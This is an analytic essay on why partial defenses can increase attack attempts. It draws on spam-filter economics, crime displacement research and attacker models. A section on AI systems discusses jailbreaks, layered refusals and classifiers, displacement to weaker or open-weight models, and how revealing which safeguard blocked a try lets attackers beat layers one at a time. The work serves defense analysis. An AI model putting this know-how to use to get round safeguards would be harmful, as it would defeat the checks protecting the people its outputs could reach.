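# When partial defenses increase the number of attacks, and which AI safeguards run that risk

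## Why blocking more attacks can bring more attempts

A partial defense lowers an attack's chance of success without bringing it to zero. Suppose someone emails a million advertisements and a new spam filter blocks 90% of them, so 100,000 arrive. If the sender responds by sending ten million, a million arrive, as many as before the filter, and the mail servers have ten times the traffic to carry. Attackers could respond in the same way to other partial defenses, such as door locks, fraud checks and the safeguards on AI systems. They could also give up. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Paul Graham (2002) expected spammers to stop if everyone had a filter as good as his, which let through about one message a week when he was getting 45 a day.

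### Attempts and successes

An attempt is one try at an attack, whether or not it works: one spam message, one intrusion, one harmful request to an AI model. Write N for the number of attempts in some period and s for the per-attempt success rate, the chance that a single attempt gets through. Then, on average,

successes = N × s

This is arithmetic, and it holds whatever attackers do. A product manager at the mail company Sendmail told InformationWeek's *Our Take* that if spam doubles in a year, a filter that lets through 10% of it will let through twice as much, even though the filter hasn't gotten worse.

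Suppose a defense cuts the success rate from s₀ to s₁, and attempts go from N₀ to N₁. Successes rise only if N₁/N₀ is larger than s₀/s₁, so attempts must grow by a larger factor than the success rate fell. If a filter that used to pass 10% of messages now passes 5%, the sender must more than double the volume to get more messages through than before. If the sender increases the volume by only 50%, successes fall by 25%. Reported attacks can therefore rise after a defense is introduced even though fewer attacks succeed.

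*How inbound traffic control improves spam filtering* (Simpson, 2008) assumes that sending a million messages through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, costs $100, and that those messages earn $5,000 when filters catch 90% of them.

| Share of spam that filters catch | Messages needed to earn $5,000 | Cost of sending | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 million | $100 | 98% |
| 95% | 2 million | $200 | 96% |
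| 99% | 10 million | $1,000 | 80% |

At these prices sending stops paying only when filters catch more than 99.8%. The success rate at which that happens, here 0.2%, is the deterrence threshold: below it a rational attacker quits. (In the model that Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, worked out, the attacker's best number of tries first rises as the success rate falls, then drops to zero.)

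Simpson's firm sold a product for slowing spam down, so he had a reason to think filters were not enough. His calculation shows that a spammer can afford to double the volume, but it doesn't explain why the spammer had not doubled it already, when every extra dollar spent on sending brought in fifty. Something must have limited the volume, perhaps a shortage of addresses or hijacked machines, and a better filter does not remove that limit. The calculation works as a prediction only for a spammer who wants a fixed income and stops on reaching it.

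Also, s does not always stay constant as N grows. Ten copies of a message that the filter already recognizes will all fail. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that large automated attacks on a given target, such as worms, typically all fail or all succeed for this reason, and asks what would change if AI made every attempt different. Suppose a target has n independent layers of defense, each of which fails with probability p. One attempt gets through with probability pⁿ, so attackers need roughly L/pⁿ attempts for a small chance L of at least one breach. In his example, ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time hold the chance of a breach to one in a thousand against five attempts. Each further layer multiplies the attempts needed for the same chance by about 2.3, and ten further layers multiply them by more than 4,000.

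That reassurance depends on attackers learning nothing from their failures. In the extreme case Lohn considers, an attacker learns from one failed probe how to beat a layer for good. Then 2n tries are enough to get through n layers, so ten layers take only twenty tries. The defender can then only hope to notice the attacker during those tries.

### Who pays for the failures

Harm is also a separate quantity, because one successful attack can do a thousand times the damage of another, and blocked attacks do harm too, mostly to people other than the attacker. Simpson describes a large company whose legitimate mail arrived hours late because its filters were still working through the spam. After his firm's product slowed the suspect traffic, the company could switch off four of its six mail servers as an experiment. Better disguises also give filters more work. Princeton CITP's *Spam is Back*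 explained at the time that when spammers began sending pictures of text, filters had to analyze images, which takes far more computing power.

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants take in about $200 million worldwide, a hundredth as much. When spam costs others so much more than it earns, a defense that prompts more attempts can leave everyone but the spammer worse off, even if the number of successes stays the same.

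Defense takes labor because someone has to review what it flags. Lohn expects that defenders could set stricter alert thresholds if AI made false alarms easier to inspect. Defenses can also harm honest users. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, an article in a computing magazine, lists the loss of important email to filters among the harms of the fight against spam. More attempts lead to more blocking of honest users when the defender tightens the filter to keep successes down. If a provider handles a million honest messages a day and its rate of wrongful blocking rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, it blocks another 4,000 of them daily.

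### More tries, other targets, better methods

Volume compensation means making more attempts at the same target because each one is less likely to succeed. Displacement means that a defense shifts attacks to another place, time, target, method, type of crime or perpetrator. The spammer in the opening example compensates by sending ten million messages to the filtered provider, and would be displaced by sending the original million to a provider with no filter. A million messages arrive either way. But if the filtered provider looked only at its own logs, it would see a tenfold increase in the spammer's attempts in the first case, and in the second it would conclude that the filter had stopped the spam entirely.

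Criminologists study displacement. According to Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, Thomas Reppetto set out five forms of it in 1976, and Robert Barr and Ken Pease added the perpetrator form in 1990. *Mythbuster* (2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), illustrates Reppetto's five forms with the example of a pickpocket. The Rotterdam case comes from CREST, a British center for research on security threats.

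| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Time | The pickpocket waits for a police patrol to end |
| Spatial | Place | He leaves the train station for a busy bus station |
| Target | Victim or object | He robs elderly people after a campaign alerts students |
| Tactical | Method | He stages a distraction instead of robbing inattentive people |
| Offense, or functional | Type of crime | He takes up shoplifting |
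| Perpetrator | Offender | Port employees in Rotterdam become involved in cocaine trafficking after the port tightens security |

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* does not accept the perpetrator type. It treats new offenders as replacements and uses "displacement" only for changes that offenders make so that they can keep offending.

Britain required steering locks on new cars from 1970. Between 1969 and 1973, the share of new cars among all stolen cars fell from 20.9% to 5.1%, but the overall rate of car theft hardly changed because thieves took older cars instead. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, a guide for police analysts, calls this one of the few documented cases in which displacement cancelled most of the gain. It adds that over a longer period the locks seem to have reduced theft for temporary use.

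According to EUCPN, full displacement is uncommon because it requires crime to be inelastic, as if a shoplifter had to steal a set number of items every week and would go wherever necessary to do it. Much crime is more casual than that. Volume compensation assumes a similar quota, since the sender wants a fixed income, so the same doubt applies to it.

A defense can also reduce attacks on targets it doesn't protect. Clarke and Weisburd proposed the term "diffusion of benefits" for this in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*. In one of their examples, a bus operator in the north of England fitted working cameras to two buses in a fleet of 80 and dummy cameras to three more. Vandalism dropped sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because the children could not tell which buses had cameras. In another case, security screens at London post offices also reduced robberies of staff and customers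 whom the screens did not protect. CREST found signs of diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it, and signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 that looked for displacement.

In an arms race, each side keeps investing in better methods in response to the other. Attackers do this to raise their success rate, s, whereas volume compensation raises the number of attempts, N. Spammers who switched from text to images, for example, were trying to restore their old success rate. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* makes a more pessimistic argument. In a race like the Cold War, one side's spending hurts the other, which may eventually quit. But filters also block a spammer's competitors, so a message that gets through arrives in an emptier inbox and is more likely to make a sale. On that view, better filters make spamming more attractive, and no amount of spending on them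 can win the race.

### The same quantities in AI systems

A safeguard is a measure to stop people from misusing or manipulating an AI system. The most basic safeguard is training a model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Many developers also add classifiers, which are separate models that screen the system's inputs or outputs and block what they flag as harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so users can run it without the developer's safeguards.

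The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that developers increasingly layer refusals, classifiers and other monitors. This resembles Lohn's layers, provided that an input that beats one layer does not tend to beat the next. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each had about a 7% chance, low enough for the defenses to look respectable in a test that allows only one attempt.

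The gap between the strongest and weakest models' safeguards has since widened. In the tests for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in August, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak tried, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each failed against many "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. Someone refused by one model can therefore rephrase and try again (volume compensation) or switch to one with weaker safeguards (displacement). They could also switch to an open-weight model. According to the 2025 update, these were less than a year behind the leading closed models.

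### When attempts rise for other reasons

Attempts often rise after a defense improves, but the defense may not be the cause. For example, spam surged in late 2006 after filters had been improving for years. eWeek's *The Spammers Strike Back* cited figures from the email security company Postini showing that spam had risen 59% in two months and 120% in a year. Simpson mentions analysts who thought the filters might have driven volume up.

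Attacks may have increased simply because they became cheaper. Princeton CITP attributed the rise in spam to spammers moving to other people's computers, which they did not pay for, and to the cost of sending falling faster than the payoff. There may also be more targets. Simpson traces the first great wave of spam to the millions of new email users whom the dot-com boom had brought online. Better detection can raise the number of recorded attacks even when the actual number hasn't changed, since a new classifier on an AI service will flag requests that nobody counted the month before.

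The increase in attempts can also be miscounted. Datamation's *Has the SpamThru Trojan Doubled Spam or Not* reported that commentators had mistaken a doubling of spam reaching inboxes for a doubling of spam sent. Its figures, from the analyst Richi Jennings for the same months of 2006, showed that spam sent had risen by at most 20% over the average of the preceding three quarters. By the identity, s, the share of spam getting past filters, must have risen by two thirds or more. Filters were doing worse that quarter, so their success is an unlikely explanation for the extra volume. Causation can also run the other way, because administrators buy more filtering when spam is already rising.

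To tell these explanations apart, a study needs to count both attempts and successes, using the same definitions before and after the defense is introduced. It needs a way to count attempts that does not depend on the new defense, such as a honeypot (a decoy server set up to attract attacks). It should track what an attack costs, and it needs a comparison group that faces the same prices and the same growth in targets but does not get the defense. Ideally, the defense would be assigned at random.

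Comparison groups can easily mislead. *Step 49* gives the example of a campaign against purse thefts from women over 60 in a shopping center, judged against thefts from women aged 45 to 59. If the thieves merely switch to the younger women, thefts in the comparison group rise and the campaign looks more effective than it was. Diffusion makes a measure look less effective than it was, because crime also falls in the comparison group. When thefts and robberies fell at London Underground stations with new cameras, they also fell at nearby stations. Researchers at the time thought this was a coincidence, but Clarke and Weisburd think the cameras could just as well have caused it.

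The dates an evaluation covers also matter, since offenders can wait out a temporary crackdown. In an illustration in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48*, a weekend operation cuts weekend crimes by 25 while crimes on Mondays and Fridays rise by 10. The midweek figures are needed to help show whether offenders changed their schedule. No evaluation design can detect all displacement. Barnes quotes Barr and Pease's conclusion that no research has convincingly shown that total displacement does not occur, and that none can. If offenders scatter across enough places and types of crime, the displaced crimes are too hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the figures.

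## Models of one attacker choosing how often to try

Simpson's spammer sends more when filters improve because he wants a fixed income. An attacker can also make up for failures simply because he needs one success against each target. A thief who has copied a company's customer database gains little by copying it again, so he makes enough tries to be fairly sure of getting in once. If each try becomes less likely to work, he may need more of them.

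### The best number of tries

Ebel and Mitra turned this into a model by simplifying an older one about allocating weapons, which the RAND Corporation considered around 1951. The defender moves first and decides how much to spend on lowering the per-attempt success rate, s. The attacker then chooses a number of tries, y. Each try costs him c, and he gains G if at least one of them works. The tries are independent, so they all fail with probability (1 − s)ʸ, and his expected profit is

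G × [1 − (1 − s)ʸ] − c × y

Suppose he has settled on y tries and is considering one more. The extra try matters only if all the others fail, and then it works with probability s, so it is worth G × s × (1 − s)ʸ on average. Every further try is worth less than the one before because he is less likely to need it. He should stop when the next try is no longer worth c. Treating y as a continuous quantity and writing λ for −ln(1 − s), which is almost the same as s when s is small, this happens when

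(1 − s)ʸ = c / (λG)

The left side is the chance that every try fails. Taking logarithms gives the best number of tries:

y = ln(λG/c) / λ

If λ is at or below c/G, the attacker's best number of tries is zero. The deterrence threshold is therefore s = 1 − e^(−c/G), which is approximately c/G when the gain is much larger than the cost of a try. This makes sense because a chance s of winning G is worth sG, so a try isn't worthwhile if c is more than sG.

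Suppose a try costs $1 and a success is worth $1,000.

| Chance that one try works | Best number of tries | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 99.9% | 4.7 | $989 |
| 10% | 44 | 99% | 4.4 | $946 |
| 1% | 230 | 90% | 2.3 | $671 |
| 0.27% | 368 | 63% | 1.0 | $262 |
| 0.15% | 271 | 33% | 0.4 | $63 |
| Below 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 0 | $0 |

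As the defense improves, the number of tries rises about fortyfold and then drops to zero. A better defense makes the next try less likely to work, but it also raises the chance that the earlier tries have failed and the attacker still needs another. The second effect is stronger until s is quite close to the threshold. The number of tries always peaks when s is e (about 2.7) times the threshold. At the peak, it equals G/c divided by e, or about 37% of the tries that the whole gain could pay for.

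The attacker's overall chance of success falls in every row, because he settles for less certainty as certainty takes more tries to reach. But it falls much less than it would if he didn't try more often. If he had stuck to 44 tries when the defender cut s from 10% to 1%, his chance would have dropped from 99% to 36%. By making 230, he keeps it at 90%. A defender who assumed a constant number of tries would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of the improvement, and one who looked only at the number of tries would think it had backfired.

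Ebel and Mitra call the rising part of the curve a classic arms race, although the attacker in their model only adds tries and never improves his methods. They also suggest that more defense can raise the defender's expected loss, since a lower s may lead the attacker to try more often. But in their formula more defense always lowers the chance of a breach, so expected loss can rise only if it includes defense spending as well as breach losses.

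That total matters to whoever pays for the defense. In one example, the defender stands to lose $100,000, the attacker stands to gain the same amount, and each try costs $10,000. The defender does best either to pay for complete deterrence or to spend nothing, and spending nothing is better if s starts above about 80%. In another example, where the attacker stands to gain $70,000 and each try costs $3,500, partial defense is the best choice for some starting values of s.

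### When every success does harm

The table's fourth column shows that a partial defense can increase the average number of successful attacks, which the overall chance of success does not show. With no defense, the attacker would make one try and succeed once. When half of his tries fail, he makes nine to guard against failure, and on average 4.7 of them work. The defense has therefore made things worse if each success is a separate injury, but the extra successes hardly matter if he is stealing a database, because the first break-in did the harm.

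*Spam* (Eaton, MacDonald and Meriluoto, 2008) models a single spammer who sends several variants of an advertisement to each person on his list, hoping that at least one will get past the filter. He earns money from a person only once, however many variants arrive. The formula for the best number of messages is the same as Ebel and Mitra's, where s is the share of messages that the filter lets through, c is the cost of a message, and G is the expected revenue from reaching one person.

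When a message costs 4% of that revenue, the spammer sends up to 9.2 messages to each person, reaching that peak when the filter blocks 90%. The number delivered peaks at 2.06, when the filter blocks 46%. Without a filter, each person would receive one message. Deliveries stay above one until the filter blocks about 89%, so most filter strengths leave people with more spam than no filter would.

Meanwhile, the spammer's chance of reaching a given person falls, from 100% to about 95% with the 46% filter. But the number of duplicates rises, and these cost him almost nothing to send while recipients have to delete them. The first model doesn't count duplicates as harm, so harm can only fall in that model. In both models, the average number of successes falls back to one at roughly the point where the number of attempts peaks.

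The effect is weaker when messages cost more. If each message costs 10% of the expected revenue, messages sent peak at 3.7 and deliveries at 1.46, and deliveries fall back below one once the filter blocks 72%. The effect disappears when a message costs more than 25% of the expected revenue. In a version of the model that allows only whole messages, a second message is worth sending only if it costs less than q(1 − q) of the revenue, where q is the share that the filter blocks. Since q(1 − q) is never more than a quarter, a filter in this version can provoke extra messages only if each costs less than a quarter of the revenue.

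Total volume also depends on how many people the spammer writes to. New addresses get harder to find as the list grows, so when a better filter lowers the profit from each person, the spammer writes to fewer people. Total volume therefore peaks at a somewhat weaker filter than the number of messages per person does. The journal version, *Filtering and email pricing as solutions to spam* (Eaton, MacDonald and Meriluoto, 2013), kept the conclusion that filtering alone may increase both the messages sent and the messages received. That conclusion is about what can happen, and the 4% and 10% are illustrations, not measurements of any spammer's costs.

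### Making each try more expensive

Eaton and colleagues also found that charging the sender for each message always reduces volume. The charge makes the next message more expensive without changing the chance that the earlier ones failed, so the spammer has no reason to send more. Charging people to open messages also reduces volume, because fewer of them will read the advertisement, which lowers the spammer's expected revenue.

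In the example with the $1,000 gain, when s is 1%, the attacker makes 230 tries and has a 90% chance of success. The defender could halve s or double the cost of a try. Either change lowers the attacker's chance of success to about 80%, since that chance depends only on the ratio of c to λ. But he makes 322 tries if s is halved and 161 if the cost is doubled. If blocked attempts are a burden, as they were for the mail servers that Simpson described, the defender should prefer to raise the cost.

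Filters make charges more effective. Without a filter, stopping spam completely requires a cost per message above the revenue a spammer expects from a person. With a filter that blocks 90% of spam, a tenth of that cost is enough. Eaton and colleagues point out that charges, like filters, also keep out some worthwhile mail.

### An attacker who sees each result

So far the attacker has had to decide on all his tries in advance. Many attackers can instead try once, look at the result, and stop as soon as they succeed. Someone who asks an AI model for forbidden help usually finds out within seconds whether it refused.

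Each try costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability s, in which case he gains G. A try therefore brings in sG on average and is worth making whenever s is above c/G. A failure doesn't change this, because the money he has spent is gone whether or not he tries again. He keeps trying until he succeeds, which takes 1/s tries on average. If s is below c/G, he never starts.

With the same $1 and $1,000, he makes an average of 2 tries when s is 50%, 10 when it is 10%, 100 when it is 1%, and 667 when it is 0.15%. The average keeps rising until it reaches 1,000 at the threshold, then drops straight to zero. Up to that point, he is certain to succeed eventually. A defense that lowers s from 10% to 0.15% costs him another $657 on average but doesn't prevent any successes. For an attacker who has to choose the number of tries in advance, the same improvement lowers the chance of success from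 99% to 33%.

Hiding the result, for example by giving a vague or useless answer where the model would otherwise refuse outright, helps when s is already low but can backfire when s is high. When s is 0.15%, an attacker who can't see his results makes 271 tries instead of 667 and usually fails. When s is 10%, an attacker who can see his results stops after about ten tries and one success, while one who can't makes 44 tries and succeeds more than four times. The second attacker is more dangerous if every success does harm. Hiding the result also keeps honest users from knowing they were wrongly blocked, and it works only if the attacker can't check the answer himself.

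A refusal can also reveal why a try failed, which is worse for the defender than revealing only that it failed. How much worse depends on the number of defenses the attacker has to get through.

### Several layers of defense

Lohn's estimate that attackers need about L/pⁿ attempts to get through n independent layers is accurate only when L, the chance of at least one breach, is small. The exact formula is

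N = ln(1 − L) / ln(1 − pⁿ)

With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, an even chance of a breach takes about 3,200 attempts. The formula gives the number of attempts that attackers would need, but not whether they would bother. Ebel and Mitra's model can supply that, with pⁿ as the success rate s. For the attacker with $1 tries and a $1,000 gain, it gives:

| Layers | Chance that one try works | Best number of tries | Chance of at least one success |
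|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 11 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 8% | 53 | 99% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 182 | 93% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 368 | 63% |
| 8 | 0.12% | 134 | 14% |
| 9 | 0.05% | 0 | 0% |

Attempts increase with each of the first seven layers, and the next two layers end them. A defender who gave up after the seventh because attacks had increased thirtyfold would be two layers short of stopping them. But if the layers tend to miss the same inputs, s falls much more slowly and may never reach the threshold.

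An attacker needs far fewer attempts if he can tell which layer stopped him and each layer stays beaten, because he can then take the layers one at a time. Lohn's formula gives about n(1 − p)/p failures in total, or 13 for the ten layers above. This makes ten layers worth attacking even for the attacker whom nine would otherwise have deterred. So a refusal that reveals which safeguard caused it could undo most of the benefit of having several.

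Detection can still stop the attacker. Lohn considers a defense with 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to beat, and a 5% chance of detection at each attempt. After each detection, the defender removes the attacker and repairs what he broke. Lohn calculates that even with 100,000 separate attackers, there is less than a 5% chance that any of them gets through undetected. More attempts help the defender here because each one is another chance to detect the attacker.

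### Finding flaws first

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treated attack and defense as a race. The attacker searches for a flaw in an AI system, and the defender tries to find and fix it first. If the attacker wins, he profits for as long as the flaw stays open. More search makes him more likely to win but costs more. The defender commits to two rates beforehand: m, the speed of finding flaws, and μ, the speed of repair after a compromise. The attacker finds flaws at a rate of r per unit of effort, earns v per unit of time while he has access, and pays c for each unit of effort. His best effort is

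a = (1/r) × [√(vrm / (cμ)) − m]

or zero if this is negative. Faster discovery increases the first term and also the amount subtracted, so effort can rise before it falls. It peaks when m is a quarter of the rate that would deter the attacker entirely. His chance of compromising the system never rises, however, and at the peak it is one half.

In Majumdar and Chavan's base case, r and c are 1, v is 4, and repair speed is 1. As m rises from 0.25 to 1, effort rises from 0.75 to 1, while the chance of compromise falls from 75% to 50%. As m rises further to 4, both fall to zero. The defender starts with m at 1, where effort peaks, so any further spending on discovery reduces effort. Majumdar and Chavan describe their numbers as illustrative, so we can't tell from the model which side of the peak real AI developers are on.

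Faster repair always reduces the attacker's effort, because it makes winning the race less valuable without changing the attacker's odds at a given level of effort. Starting from the point where effort peaks, doubling the speed of either discovery or repair lowers the chance of compromise from 50% to 29%, but effort falls from 1 to 0.83 with faster discovery and to 0.41 with faster repair. Repair also shortens compromises, so harm can fall by more than half while the number of successes stays the same. In one comparison, two defenders both have a 58% chance of compromise, but the one who also invested in repair suffers an average of 0.25 units of compromised time instead of 0.58.

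*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) gives a different reason why an attacker's investment can rise and then fall as the defender invests more. The attacker in this model invests in AI that both strengthens attacks and weakens the defender's tools. Weakening those tools becomes more attractive when the defender has more of them. If the AI weakens defenses only slightly, the attacker gives up at a moderate level of defense. If it weakens them somewhat more, his investment first rises with the defender's and then falls. If it weakens them a great deal, his investment stays high.

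In some models, better defenses never lead the attacker to do more. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the attacker invests less in his capabilities as prevention improves, with a 98% drop over the range in the paper's example. In this model, prevention reduces the return on every unit of capability by the same proportion, so failure never makes a further unit more useful. Simpson's spammer would not send more either if he had no income target, because he would already be sending as much as he could. Attempts can rise only if the attacker wants a limited amount of something, such as one copy of a database, or is in a contest that he can still win by doing more.

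### Where the assumptions fail

Ebel and Mitra's curve depends on tries being independent. An attacker who can only repeat the same try should stop after one. In the weapons model they simplified, each attacking unit was more likely to get through when more units attacked, as happens when an attack overwhelms the defenses. That would favor large attacks over small ones. Tests that measure success over many tries could show whether tries against AI models are close to independent.

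The defender may also learn from attempts, so that s falls as they accumulate. Majumdar and Chavan give a formula for how many rounds of testing it takes to repair every flaw in a fixed set, if each round hits one flaw at random and repairs hold. For 1,000 flaws that each need their own repair, it takes about 7,500 rounds. If the flaws belong to ten families of 100 and one repair covers a whole family, it takes about 29. A persistent attacker may be doing some of this testing for the defender. But longer conversations and new tools keep adding flaws to AI systems, so there can always be some flaw left even if each one is eventually fixed.

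Attackers also run out of money and time. Suppose the attacker with the $1,000 prize can afford only 100 tries. He still makes 9 when s is 50% and 44 when it is 10%. As s falls further, he makes more tries until he reaches 100, and he keeps making 100 until s reaches the threshold. His chance of success is 63% instead of 90% when s is 1%, and 24% instead of 63% when s is 0.27%. A limited budget therefore flattens the peak and makes partial defenses considerably more effective. A service's limit on tries would do the same if the attacker couldn't get around it with more accounts.

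*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds limits like these into a method for estimating the risk from an AI assistant. Its attackers are novices with less than $30,000, each willing to spend a limited amount of time. The paper defines an attempt as a whole project lasting more than two weeks, which can include any number of jailbreak tries. The method uses the time paid testers need to get past the safeguards to estimate how many projects would still succeed, so extra tries within a project count as extra time. It holds the number of projects per year fixed, so it cannot account for safeguards that change how many people start one.

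The same method includes punishment. Evaluators don't ban the testers, but each time they would have, they add the time needed to get a new account. A ban then works like Eaton and colleagues' charge per message. Suppose every failed try also carries a 1% chance of a $400 loss, so a $1 try costs about $5 on average. The deterrence threshold rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. At s = 1%, the attacker makes about 70 tries instead of 230, and his chance of success drops from 90% to about 50%. Partial defenses are most likely to increase attempts when a blocked try costs the attacker nothing.

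Costs that the attacker has to pay before the first try, such as buying tools, can make the whole attack unprofitable, but they don't change the best number of tries if he does attack. Ebel and Mitra leave these costs out, while noting that real attacks may involve large ones. With $500 to pay up front, the attacker quits when s falls to about 0.54%. Attempts therefore rise to a little over 300 and then drop to zero before reaching the peak.

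Lastly, the attacker has to know s, the chance that each try succeeds. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) states this assumption and suggests that he might estimate s by studying the target beforehand. If his estimate is too high, he may attack a system that should have deterred him. Suppose s is really 0.05%, half the threshold, but he believes it is 0.27%. He commits in advance to 368 tries, loses about $200 on average, and has a 17% chance of getting in.

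An attacker who sees his results can correct such a mistake, but only by failing many times. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that each try works 1% of the time and an even chance that the system is unbeatable. Each failure makes it more likely that the system is unbeatable. If a try still costs $1 and a success is worth $1,000, he should stop only after 219 straight failures. Each attacker like him would therefore make 219 attempts against even a perfect new defense.

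## Models of many attackers and unequally protected targets

In the models so far, attackers don't compete for targets, and any defense protects all targets equally. But spammers compete for the same buyers, and some people have better filters than others. When the better filters improve, people with worse ones may get more spam.

### Better filters for some people

*The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail* (Reshef and Solan, 2005) models K spammers who write to two groups of users. One group has good filters, which let through a share r of spam, and the other has poor filters, which let through more. Some users in each group are potential buyers. Each message that reaches a potential buyer has a small chance, 1 − p, of making a sale, and nobody buys more than once a year. The spammers can't tell users apart, so each sends every user the same number of messages. Each spammer's share of the sales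 equals his share of the messages sent. Each adjusts his volume until no small change would raise his profit.

In this model, raising the cost per message always reduces the total volume of spam. Improving the good filters always reduces the spam that reaches the people who have them, but it can also lead spammers to send more in total, in which case people with poor filters receive more than before.

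Whether volume rises depends on how saturated the well-filtered group is. Write z for the number of messages sent to each user in a year, so that a well-filtered user receives rz. Reshef and Solan's proof shows that a slightly better filter increases z if

rz × (−ln p) > K

When few messages sell, −ln p is almost equal to 1 − p, so the left side is approximately the number of purchases a well-filtered buyer would make in a year if he bought every time a message persuaded him. Since he buys only once, a high number means that most messages reach people who have already bought. A better filter makes an extra message less likely to arrive, but if it does arrive, the buyer is less likely to have bought already. In a saturated market, the second effect can outweigh the first and make the extra message more valuable. The threshold rises with the number of spammers because they also send messages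 to take sales from each other, and a better filter leaves fewer sales to take.

Suppose there are two spammers, half the users have no filter, and 1% of the messages that reach potential buyers make a sale. A message costs about 0.065% of the yearly revenue available from the average user.

| Share of spam that the good filter lets through | Messages sent to each user | Messages reaching a well-filtered user | Average messages reaching a user |
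|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 776 | 776 | 776 |
| 50% | 796 | 398 | 597 |
| 25% | 827 | 207 | 517 |
| 12.5% | 770 | 96 | 433 |
| 6.25% | 617 | 39 | 328 |

When the good filter lets through 50% of messages, a well-filtered buyer receives enough for about four sales. That is more than the number of spammers, so a better filter increases the number of messages sent. At 25%, the buyer receives enough for about two sales, and the number sent is near its peak. Between those two rows, people without filters get 4% more spam, while the well-filtered get 48% less. The average number of messages that reach a user falls throughout. If each message cost twice as much, spammers would send 422 messages per user with the 50% filter, and improving it to 25% would reduce that to 398.

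In the model by Eaton and colleagues, a filter can increase the spam its own user receives, because the spammer sends extra messages in case some are blocked. That can't happen here, because a single message rarely sells anything and spammers send hundreds even without a filter.

Competition increases the amount of spam but reduces how much filters increase it. A single spammer with the same costs would send each user 273 messages if nobody had a filter and 359 with the 25% filter, an increase of 31%. With two spammers the increase is 7%, and with many it is close to zero.

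That matters because the real market was crowded, with about 200 spammers by the estimate in *Analysis of Do-Not-Spam Registry* (Reshef and Solan, 2005). The paper put the cost of a message at $0.000002 and the profit from a sale at $100, and assumed that 5% of users were potential buyers and that the best filters let through 4% of spam. With a 1% chance of a sale per message, the model predicts about 2.5 million messages per user per year. Roughly 100,000 of them get past the best filters, enough for 1,000 sales to each buyer, so the condition for a rise in volume holds easily. But the rise is negligible, because nearly every potential buyer buys something anyway and the spammers already spend almost all of that revenue competing for the sale.

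The predicted volume, about 6,800 messages per user per day, is also far too high. *Mitigating the Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (Pavlov, Melville and Plice, 2005) cited an estimate of 12.4 billion spam messages a day worldwide. At 6,800 messages each, that would be enough for fewer than two million users.

Reshef worked for an anti-spam company, Blue Security. Anyone can check the proofs, but he and Solan also concluded that unless sending spam becomes more expensive, the huge investment in filters only floods the internet with more of it. This goes further than their theorem, which shows only that filters can increase the volume of spam, and with their own figures the increase is tiny.

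Their paper on a registry covers people who stop receiving spam altogether. If sending is cheap and people with poor filters join the registry, the remaining users are harder to reach on average, so spammers send more to each of them. If people with good filters join, spammers send less to each remaining user. Total volume falls in both cases because there are fewer people to send spam to.

### An emptier inbox

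*Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, an article in Communications of the ACM, argues that filters might also increase spam by blocking a message's competitors. It treats readers' limited attention as a shared resource and compares spammers to fishing boats, which each keep their own catch but deplete a stock they all depend on.

The article relies on models such as one by Pavlov and colleagues, who simulated an organization with 10,000 inboxes and two advertisers. The advertisers paid $5 per thousand messages and set their budgets in proportion to past profits. Without a filter, spam grew until overwhelmed readers deleted most of it. Profits then fell, and volume leveled off. In another run, the organization began filtering in the third year. Each inbox received less spam, readers responded to a larger share of it, and profits rose. The advertisers spent more, and total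 volume ended up higher than without the filter.

A filter leads spammers to send more only if readers respond much more to each message when they receive less spam. Suppose a filter halves the number of messages that arrive. Each message sent is then half as likely to be delivered, so it becomes more valuable only if the response to each delivered message more than doubles. People would therefore have to buy more in total when they receive half as much spam. If they bought the same total amount, the response rate would exactly double, and spammers would have no reason to change their volume.

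Pavlov and colleagues cited evidence that response rates fall as advertising increases, including a study of a company in Finland whose customers were less likely to visit advertised links when it emailed them more often. But total responses can keep rising while the response rate falls, so this evidence doesn't show that the effect is strong enough. All three also worked on *Unsolicited Commercial E-Mail* (Melville, Stevens and colleagues, 2006), which found no growth trend in spam among 47 million messages received over a year.

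### Attackers who quit

The number of attempts is the number of attackers multiplied by the average number of attempts each one makes. The economists Gary Becker and Isaac Ehrlich treated crime as a choice people make by comparing its returns with those of the alternatives. On that view, a defense that makes attacks less profitable drives out the people who were barely better off attacking. Those who stay may make more attempts, but the total can still fall. If 1,000 attackers make ten attempts each, and a defense drives out 600 of them while the other 400 increase to 20 attempts each, the total falls from 10,000 to 8,000.

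Reshef and Solan kept the number of spammers fixed when they calculated the effect of better filters. Suppose each of the two spammers in the table also has fixed costs equal to 22% of the revenue available from all users. When the good filter lets through 50% of spam, each spammer earns about 24% of that revenue before fixed costs, so both can stay in business. When it lets through 25%, each would earn about 20%, so one quits and the other then sends 359 messages to each user. The better filter would have raised volume from 796 to 827 messages per user if both spammers had stayed, but because one quits, volume falls by more than half. People without filters also benefit.

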